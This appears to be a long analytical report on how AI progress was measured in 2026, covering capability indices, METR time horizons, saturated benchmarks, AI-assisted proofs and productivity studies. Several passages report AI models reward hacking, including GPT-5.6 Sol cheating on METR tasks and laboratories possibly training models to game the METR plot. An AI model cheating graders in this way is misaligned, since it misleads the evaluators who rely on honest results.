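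In the week after GPT-6 Astra's launch, changes to the index erased Anthropic's five-point lead, though neither model had changed. On version 4.1.1, Astra had 61 points and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had 66, according to *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, a report by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber. Four days later, version 4.2 dropped a science test that the models had nearly mastered and added new ones, and the scores became 55 and 57. Three days after that, version 4.3 added two tests of command-line work and workflow automation, and the models tied at 53.

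The changes had good reasons, including raising the share of private questions, which models can't have memorised, from 20% to 45% over the same versions. But scores are comparable only within a version, so a yearly gain calculated across versions would be meaningless. The ECI has a similar problem when Epoch refits it, though Epoch recalculates the old models' scores along with the new ones.

Effort settings also confuse comparisons. A model set to high effort reasons for longer before it answers, which costs more and usually helps. Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6 Astra at 57 on its highest setting and 43 on its lowest. That 14-point range is wider than the 11 points that separated Astra from GLM-5.3 Flash, the leading open-weight model, on version 4.3. PYMNTS reported that Claude Fable 5.2 took first place from Gemini 4 Carbon in November with 65 points. According to thezvi, that was its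 score at maximum effort, and one setting lower it tied with its rivals at 62.

Two models with the same score can differ in cost. Artificial Analysis (2026) calculated that an average task cost $3.26 with Astra and $7.63 with Fable 5.1 when the two models tied at 53 on the index. A laboratory that can run twice as many copies for the same money may have an advantage that the index doesn't measure.

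The comparisons that laboratories publish can be uneven in several ways at once. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI claimed a 5.5-point advantage for Astra over Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional assignments. Astra ran at its second-highest setting and Fable at its highest, which if anything favoured Fable. But Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine on which another model had stepped in. Fable's score on the full test would be 7.4 points higher if it had passed all nine than if it had failed them all, a difference larger than the advantage OpenAI claimed.

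The nine tasks are missing because of Anthropic's safety filters. *Testing Mythos and Fable, Moving Beyond SWE-bench, Nvidia's Open Contender* describes how the filters worked for Claude Fable 5. They checked each prompt for questions about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or AI engineering. In Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the prompts that the filters caught. Evaluators who used the programming interface got a refusal and had to either retry with Opus or record a failure. A published score for Fable can therefore include answers from Opus, or count a refusal as inability.

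Harnesses can change the gap between two models as well as their scores. On ARC-AGI-3, the test of unfamiliar games, GPT-6.2 Astra and its cheaper sibling Sol scored 100% and 98.2% in a harness that uses features designed by OpenAI. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a neutral harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. In that harness, the two models scored 70.3% and 54.9%. Astra's lead over Sol was less than two points in the first harness and more than 15 in the neutral one.

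### Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

The table below measures the followers' lag in two ways, using Epoch's scores up to early August 2026. Claude Fable 5 then held the record, with 162.5 points. "Lag by points" is the follower's distance from Fable 5 divided by 14 points a year. "Lag by date" is the time from the release of the first public model to reach the follower's score to the release of the follower itself.

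| Developer and model | Released in 2026 | ECI (90% range) | Lag by points | Lag by date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, Kimi K3 | 16 July | 157.3 (154.7–159.7) | 4.4 months | 4.4 months |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3.8 Max | 2 August | 156.4 (154.6–158.3) | 5.2 months | 4.9 months |
| DeepSeek, V4 Flash 0731 | 31 July | 154.4 (152.2–156.1) | 7.0 months | 7.6 months |
| Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July | 154.3 (152.1–156.6) | 7.0 months | 6.9 months |
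| xAI, Grok 4.5 | 8 July | 153.9 (152.4–155.9) | 7.4 months | 6.9 months |
| Thinking Machines, Inkling-Small | 15 July | 150.2 (147.2–151.9) | 10.6 months | 9.2 months |

The two methods agree closely because the frontier had risen so steadily. Meta and xAI were about seven months behind. Two Chinese developers, Moonshot and Alibaba, were closer, although the ranges overlap. Meta and xAI have both released newer models since. Meta was still behind in September, when its Muse Spark 1.3 scored 48 on the Artificial Analysis index and the leaders scored 53.

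Such a snapshot can mislead because a company's public score rises only when it releases a better model, so the company looks furthest behind just before its next release. At the start of August, Google's best public score was still the 154.6 points of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from February. By the formula, Google was nearly seven months behind, no better than Meta. By early November, its Gemini 4 Carbon was at the top of the Artificial Analysis index, which suggests that the August figure overstated Google's lag.

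Most other estimates of China's lag are slightly higher than those for Moonshot and Alibaba. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* finds that the best Chinese models score as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates a gap of six to seven months. Epoch separately compared open-weight models, many of which are Chinese, with closed models in cybersecurity. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well in October as closed models had six to seven months earlier.

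Chinese companies stay this close with far less computing power. In the previous year, Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI. ChinaTalk attributes this to "drafting", a cycling term for saving energy by riding behind someone else. A follower can train on the leader's outputs, which is called distillation, or adopt techniques the leader has already discovered. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help China would be 13 to 14 months behind. If the Americans stopped publishing and selling models, Chinese companies that are six months behind might therefore need longer than six months to reach the current American level.

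Many people in Washington believe China is closer than any of these figures suggest. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* attributes this belief to mistaking Chinese ambitions for achievements and Chinese resources for working capabilities.

Amodei gave his own estimate in his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he thinks the gap between American frontier laboratories seldom exceeds a few months, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Epoch's scores support the first claim for OpenAI and Anthropic. They support it for Meta and xAI only if seven months counts as a few, or if Amodei does not count those two as frontier laboratories. The low end of his range for China is roughly the highest public estimate. He can see Anthropic's unreleased models, which Epoch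 cannot score, but not his competitors'. He also wants American companies to slow down, which is easier to defend if their lead over China is larger.

In the same essay he called a six-week delay to Anthropic's next model "very substantial". Six weeks of progress equals 1.6 ECI points, about half the distance from a leading model's score to the edge of its range, so outsiders may not be able to detect a delay of that length.

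### Models the public cannot use

Every figure so far starts from the date on which customers could use a model. For the race itself, the date on which the laboratory finished it is more important, because its own researchers can use it from then on. If both dates are known, the correction is simple:

lead at finishing = lead at release + leader's delay − follower's delay

If every laboratory takes equally long to release a model after finishing it, the delay doesn't change the gap between them in the public ranking, however long it is. The ranking understates the leader's lead if the leader holds its models back for longer than its followers do, and overstates it if the leader releases them sooner.

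Estimates of the gap between laboratories can depend on whether they count models that have not been released, as an online forum exchange, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, shows. One participant put the gap at under two months, because Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 54 on the Artificial Analysis index and Claude Opus 4.6, from February, scored 53. Another replied that Anthropic already had Mythos internally in February, while Moonshot had probably released Kimi within a couple of weeks of finishing it, and put the true gap at about six months. The estimate also depended on which index and rival model were used. On the ECI, Kimi K2.6 was four points below Opus 4.6 and six and a half months behind the best public model at the time.

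The same correction brings Epoch's figures for China closer to Amodei's. If Chinese companies release a model two weeks after finishing it and American companies wait one month, a public gap of four and a half to six and a half months becomes five to seven. If American companies wait four months, roughly the time from Mythos's internal use in February to the public release of Fable 5 in June, the gap becomes eight to ten months, well inside Amodei's six to 12. Four months is probably near the top of the range for such delays, since Anthropic held Mythos back over its hacking abilities.

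Anthropic's delays are the best documented, because METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, examined the company's internal research in the autumn. The Indian Express lists three unreleased models from METR's report. Anthropic finished training them in July, in August or September, and in September or October. None was public when METR reported on 5 November, so the July model had already waited at least three months. Fable 5.2 came out four days later, but it is unclear from the report's codenames which of the three it was, if any. The delay was between three and a little over four months if it was the July model, and between one and ten weeks if it was the newest.

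OpenAI has published another kind of evidence, the training loss of an unreleased model. On the chart Parekh reproduces, the loss fell from about 0.83 for GPT-5.6 Sol in July to 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra in November, or roughly 0.016 a month. The unreleased model's loss is near 0.73, which at that pace puts it a little under two months ahead of anything OpenAI sells. This estimate is rough because the values are read off a chart.

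Other OpenAI models have been absent from the rankings for other reasons. The company shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, and it limits GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. The Next Web reported that in October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. A comparison of products that month would have missed the model that produced OpenAI's most striking work in mathematics.

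Restricted versions of models distort the ranking in a similar way. Anthropic's public scores are mostly for Fable 5.2 rather than Mythos 5.2, and Fable's filters can lower its scores in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic's researchers are not limited to what Fable's customers can do, so a ranking of public models will tend to place the company too low on those subjects.

Counting unreleased models can also change which laboratory appears to have been ahead in the past. In Epoch AI's table, OpenAI led from December 2025 until Fable 5 appeared in June. The table leaves out Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had in use by February. If Mythos Preview was nearly as good as Fable 5, it was much better than OpenAI's best public model that month, and Anthropic may have been ahead for much of OpenAI's time at the top of the public ranking. However, OpenAI also had unreleased models, and without their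 scores outsiders cannot determine which laboratory was ahead.

Internal measurements would not settle how far apart the laboratories are either. Anthropic has its own version of the ECI, but according to a third-party guide to the index, *Epoch AI*, that version relies on hundreds of mostly private benchmarks with few links to the public ones. Its scores are therefore not comparable with Epoch's. An internal model may also be less useful than its score implies if it still needs the safety and reliability work that precedes release.

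The public tie at 174 is therefore compatible with a lead of a month or two for either OpenAI or Anthropic. Public scores will become a poorer guide over time because, according to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Until it resumes, its public score will stay roughly the same, even if its researchers are using better models.

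## Reading benchmark scores and task lengths

The score of 174 that OpenAI and Anthropic share on the ECI ranks their models but doesn't describe any work those models can do. METR, the group that examined Anthropic's research in the autumn, expresses ability in a more familiar unit. Its time horizon is the length of task, in the working time of a skilled person, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure, and investors now follow it as well as researchers. METR gets most of its money from private philanthropies. The major AI companies give it free computing credits in exchange for help in testing their models, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*

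### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR first times software engineers, machine-learning specialists and cybersecurity experts, who have about five years' experience on average, as they try to finish each task as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so two successes of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. The suite has 228 tasks, from looking up a fact to training a small model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the tasks lack usable timings, and METR relies on an expert's figure for those.

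The people METR hires have never seen the code before, so METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project would probably need less time.

METR then runs the model six times on each of the same tasks, in a harness that gives it tools. A program grades the results, and reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which a model gets a passing grade by exploiting the grader instead of doing the work. METR does not count the time the model takes, though the model is usually several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes.

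Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the probability that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person t minutes. The number α reflects the model's ability, and β is how much the left side falls each time the task length doubles. At a 50% success rate the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

For example, *tdko's Shortform*, by the forum user tdo (2025), lists METR's results for GPT-5 on the original suite as 137 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points correspond to α = 4.01 and β = 0.565, and the formula gives the rest of the curve.

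| Time a person needs | Predicted success of GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 89% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 137 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon because the success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of four is 1.39. Halving the task length adds only 0.565 to the log odds, so going from even odds to four to one takes about two and a half halvings, which shortens the task by a factor of 5.5. A 99% success rate would take more than eight halvings, leaving a task of about 30 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

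The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons can be wider still. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 14 hours at 50% and one hour at 80%. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, which would make the 80% horizon about a third of the 50% one. Neither GPT-5 nor Opus 4.6 fits this model. One likely reason is that tasks differ in more than length. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Someone choosing work for a model therefore needs to know the kind of task as well as its length.

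### From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026, restricted | at least 16 hours |

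The first four values come from the larger suite that METR (2026) introduced in January. In March, METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons, which lowered them by up to 20%. The figure for Opus 4.6 seems to include this correction, which would explain why it is lower than Todd's.

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has been faster since 2024, with estimated doubling times ranging from three to just over four months.

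Time-horizon estimates depend heavily on the choice of tasks. GPT-5's estimate rose from 137 to 214 minutes when METR changed task suites. METR notes that the new estimates generally fall within the wide uncertainty ranges of the old ones.

Equal steps on the chart also don't represent equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. They found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases. This makes the early part of the trend look more impressive than it was, but does not affect the more recent part, where difficulty rises steadily with length.

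### Why the horizon stopped being readable

A fitted curve can locate the 50% point only if the suite contains tasks that the model usually fails. By spring 2026, METR's suite had too few of these. Its longest task takes a person about 30 hours, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks. Understanding AI reports that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in the suite and that METR's uncertainty range for the model ran from 5 to 66 hours. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that any value above 16 hours was unreliable.

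Cheating made the next result even harder to interpret. In June METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11 hours, 71 hours, or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model had cheated. Scoring those runs as failures gives a lower horizon than scoring them as successes, and neither choice is clearly right, because a model that cheats might also have been able to do the task honestly. The highest value is about 25 times the lowest, equal to a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. It is also nine times the length of the longest task, so it depends on extending the curve far beyond the data. METR does not regard the three figures as robust.

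A laboratory could also raise its model's measured time horizon by training it for the test. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite had only six tasks between two and four hours long, mostly from cybersecurity contests, and that descriptions of the tasks are public. Training on similar contests might add hours to a model's measured horizon without making it much better at anything else.

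Other evaluations besides METR's also run out of difficult tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tried to measure how long a task Astra can do without writing out its reasoning. The result was a rough guess because the model had saturated 10 of the 37 benchmarks.

In July METR proposed another way to measure progress, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement for the same money. Below that budget the agent is cheaper. The measure has no obvious ceiling because it tracks the size of an improvement rather than whether a model passes or fails. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors spend roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, and the models' horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.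 GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains of about 1% and 1.5%, while GPT-5 made no gain that held up when METR checked.

METR updated its time horizon measure on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents results for public models on work related to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds open-ended tasks and some that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the old suite. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but the models are weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding.

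### Two benchmarks the best models nearly solved

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of difficult mathematical problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

The two scores come from different sets of problems. Epoch published a corrected version of FrontierMath in June 2026, with 43 problems in Tier 4, after finding errors in 42% of all the benchmark's problems. Faulty problems could explain some of the early failures, but not a rise of more than 90 points.

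Scores rose faster on ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games, all of which people can solve. The best score in ARC Prize's neutral harness was 0.5% in March 2026, 30.2% in July and 62.7% in September, when GPT-6 Astra set it. Astra's other score, 99.9%, relied on OpenAI features that manage what the model keeps in its context during a long game, which matters a great deal when each move depends on what the player learned earlier.

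The 37-point gap between the two harnesses is larger than the model's lead over July's record. The neutral harness is better for comparing laboratories, because every model gets the same support, while OpenAI's harness better shows what GPT-6.2 Astra can do with support built for it. The benchmark isn't saturated in the neutral harness, where even Astra reached only 70.3%, though OpenAI described it as saturated.

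Saturation is good evidence that models can do the kind of task tested, provided they did not learn the answers beforehand. It is much weaker evidence of generality, because the designers chose the tasks partly for ease of grading. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. thezvi similarly complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted.

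A saturated test is also a poor way to compare laboratories. Once two models answer nearly every question correctly, a gap of a few points may come from faulty questions or luck.

### Leaked questions, faulty questions and chosen charts

Contamination occurs when a model's training text includes a benchmark's questions and answers, which makes its score partly a measure of memory. Keeping questions private helps but does not remove the problem if a developer helped pay for them. Epoch AI disclosed in January 2025 that OpenAI had commissioned the original FrontierMath problems and had access to most of them. That does not mean OpenAI trained on them, but outsiders have to take the company's word that it didn't.

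OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, in February 2026 and concluded that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. It also examined the 138 tasks that models most often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 tasks or one in six of the whole set, had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. A model could therefore lose points for correct code, while one that remembered the expected solution would pass. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September, and thezvi reports that Epoch's reviews have found severe problems in other common benchmarks too.

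Developers choose which results to publish. OpenAI's charts for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol cover nine benchmarks, one of them internal. In most of them, its models roughly match Anthropic's best scores at a far lower price. thezvi notes that the most extreme of these charts comes first and shows Fable 5.2 at its most expensive setting, where the extra cost brings little benefit. Other charts in the release omit competitors. A selection of accurate scores can still be misleading, so independent tests deserve more weight than launch announcements.

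### Mathematics without an answer key

Benchmark questions have known answers, so they can't show whether a model can discover something new. Open mathematical problems can, and a model is unlikely to have seen their solutions in training because usually none have been published. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the list of these problems, replied that GPT-5 had found solutions in existing papers he had not known about. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 produced an argument for Erdős problem 728, and a system from the company Harmonic turned it into a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each step.

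The results of autumn 2026 are far more ambitious. In September OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids move. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery* says OpenAI solved part of the problem and repeats The Guardian's report that the effort involved $15 million and 10,000 AI systems. By 20 November, mathematicians thought OpenAI's proof appeared correct but had not fully vetted it, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic researcher says Claude AI produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

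Many of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI published in October include Lean proofs. The Next Web reported OpenAI's warning that the results without one could contain errors, so 722 is not a count of established theorems.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. A standard formula predicts about 37.6 billion primes among the first trillion whole numbers and is wrong by only 38,262 (Freedom Bunker, *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?*, 2026). The hypothesis limits how large that error can get, even for numbers too large to check by counting.

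Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean. A computer can confirm that each step follows from the last, but experts still have to check that the code states the right problem and contains no hidden assumptions, as International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains. The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, two organisations in the Lean community, announced the next day that both the statement and the proof were correct. Two independent tools had matched Alpöge's theorem to the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, and separate programs had checked the proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

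Their certificate covers the classical hypothesis. Alpöge also claims a proof of the generalized version, which has wider consequences. thezvi reports that Anthropic also claims to have proved that VP differs from VNP. This problem is an algebraic analogue of whether P equals NP, but the proof would not settle that question.

A proof can be correct before anyone understands it. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medallist, said that no human yet fully understands the Riemann proof. Head Topics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University expects a proof that passes a computer check to satisfy him too, but only once he has worked through it. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, which should make it easier to understand. The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award the prize.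 Its rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years.

Claude's share of the proof is harder to establish. Alpöge writes that, over about six weeks, he steered the project towards the right setting and Claude supplied the decisive step. He works for Anthropic and made his announcement the day after its shares began trading, though he calls the timing "horrible" and denies any connection. Outsiders have checked the theorem independently, but they rely on his account of who contributed what. If that account is accurate, Claude had an original idea on a problem that generations of mathematicians had failed to solve, but a specialist had chosen the problem and the approach.

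### Whether checkable tasks are the easy part

A computer can grade almost all of this work, including the Riemann proof. Sceptics argue that AI does so well at it because automatic grading suits reinforcement learning. Laboratories can't easily use the same method to train a model to choose a research direction, because success may take months to recognise.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, bases his criticism on differences that METR itself had listed between its tasks and ordinary work. A program scores every METR task, which leaves little room for value judgments. The model does not have to cooperate or compete with anyone, it seldom has to economise on a scarce resource, and its mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks and that their results dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic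 tests. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, rejects the premise that the time a person needs for a task measures how hard it is for AI.

METR's November update supports the sceptics. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, a normal part of its work, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that weakness on open-ended tasks did not surprise him.

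Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses evidence from inside the laboratories to estimate that the 80% horizon on real tasks is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons estimated from benchmarks are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

Even if the sceptics are right that horizons are shorter, they can still grow rapidly. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, although the horizons differed greatly. In OpenAI's own research, agents completed without help 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. These figures would put the 50% horizon on real work at roughly two hours, far below the 16 hours or more that METR measured for Mythos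 Preview. But OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, so better models may not account for the whole gain.

The two sides disagree mainly about how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to other tasks. If performance on real work lags behind benchmarks by a constant factor, steady doubling soon makes up for it, since even a hundredfold shortfall takes only about seven doublings. Naam denies that the factor is constant. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts, so the gap is widening. Four months of data from one company are not enough to settle the question. The evaluation-design task cannot settle it yet either, because the models have never succeeded at it and there is no trend to measure.

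## Checking test results against paid work

Tasks in paid work are rarely specified as fully as test questions. The instructions may be vague, the relevant facts may be scattered across old emails and half-finished files, and somebody has to check the result. Reliability also matters more in a long job, because one mistake can spoil the steps that follow. A model can therefore get the highest score on many tests and still save its users little time.

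### OpenAI's GDPval

OpenAI built GDPval to test models on work that people are paid to do. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, asked professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write tasks based on their own jobs, such as preparing a price quote for a medical equipment customer. The full set has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and each takes an expert about seven hours on average. Another expert in the same occupation then compares a model's work with a professional's, without being told which is which, and picks the better one or calls a tie.

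In 2025 the best model won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. It was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which makes it hard to argue that OpenAI had tilted the test towards its own products. By February 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, with 60% wins and 14% ties, according to Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

That does not mean the model could do 74% of the work in those occupations, because each GDPval task comes with complete instructions and all the necessary files, and the model never has to consult a colleague. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context. Brand and Burnham also looked at APEX-Agents, a test of banking, consulting and legal tasks in which the model must search through many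 irrelevant files. The top score in February was only 30%, although the tasks take experts about two hours. The irrelevant files may not be the only reason for the low score, since the test's creators revised the tasks to make them harder for models.

GDPval also provides a way to calculate the cost of checking. Suppose an expert lets the model try once, reviews the result and redoes the whole task if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

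M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the model's working time, R is the review time, w is the share of tasks on which the model's version wins, and H is the time the expert would need without AI. On average H was 404 minutes and R was 109. GPT-5 needed about four and a half minutes and won 39% of the time, so the expected total was 360 minutes. The model worked 90 times faster than the expert but made the expert only 1.12 times faster. With the older GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time, the expert would have been slower than without AI.

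At these review times, a model has to win about 28% of the time before it makes the expert any faster. GPT-5.2 Pro's 60% win rate would make the expert about 1.5 times faster if the other numbers stayed the same. Even a model that always won would make the expert only about 3.6 times faster, because the review would still take 109 minutes.

The formula understates how useful the model is, because an expert can often repair a weak draft instead of starting again. But it also leaves out the harm from serious mistakes, which pushes the estimate the other way. Graders judged roughly 3% of GPT-5's losing deliverables catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, like a false diagnosis. A firm that can't identify these in advance has to check every deliverable.

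### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index sets a higher standard because a model has to complete a whole freelance project. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, developed it with Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 projects, mostly past work bought from freelancers. The projects include product animations, floor plans, music and data analysis, and on average took a person 28.9 hours and cost $633. Human judges compare the model's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

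The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects at launch in October 2025. In July 2026 Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives Fable's score as 16.1% in his newsletter *Import AI 464* (2026).

Better models account for only part of the rise. Brand and Burnham note that early agents had one hour per project and little relevant software. By July, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised drafts. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other two models, because it costs more to run. It still failed on about 84% of the projects, and this is stronger evidence of its limits because it had the brief, the files, the tools and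 plenty of time.

The index leaves out projects that require physical work or conversation with a client, which should be hard for models. Models do comparatively well at back-end programming, but the index leaves that out too because the judges can't easily inspect it in a web browser. Its projects lean heavily towards visual and audio work, so 15.8% is not an estimate of the share of all remote work that AI can do.

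In the Center for AI Safety's July findings, an automated judge that had matched human ratings of earlier models gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9%, nearly three times the rate from human graders. The judge could still rank the models, but human graders are needed to measure how much work AI can finish. The Center also found that success did not fall as projects got longer. METR's time horizon is based on the assumption that it does, so a model with a 16-hour horizon on programming tasks can't necessarily do a two-hour job in music or design.

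Agents' Last Exam, which OpenAI used in its November launch, tests AI models on professional assignments. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* leaderboard, Gemini 4 Carbon scores 77.4% but passes only 45.9% of the tasks. The score presumably gives credit for partly completed work, which a client may not pay for.

### Trials with experienced developers

A randomised trial can measure how much AI helps people without relying on their own estimates. In early 2025 METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 tasks from their own projects. METR then randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers took about a fifth longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to make them faster, and afterwards they believed it had. The result is now out of date because it concerns the tools of early 2025, and it covers only developers who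 knew their code extremely well.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025. The blogger Dubach reports results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, but the uncertainty range for each estimate included a slowdown.

METR (2026) reported in February that more developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and that 30–50% of participants withheld some tasks. Even in the first trial, one developer held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI (*I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*). If AI helps most with the tasks people withhold, the results underestimate its value. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase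 (quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*).

Asking people directly produces larger numbers. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026. METR doubts that the gains were this large. Its own staff, who know how badly the developers in the first trial misjudged their speed, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

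### A company that set out to double its output

Company records cover far more work than a trial can, but they lack random assignment. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a developer submits for review before they join the main program. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

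The average developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that increase may not be due to AI, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same over those months. Their main estimate is that adopting AI multiplied output by 1.46, though some of their other methods give lower figures.

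The median pull request nearly doubled in length, so the developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. But the number of pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing code grew by half. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers replaced most of the missing human review. The rate at which developers had to undo changes did not rise, which is reassuring, but this measure misses faults that take longer to appear.

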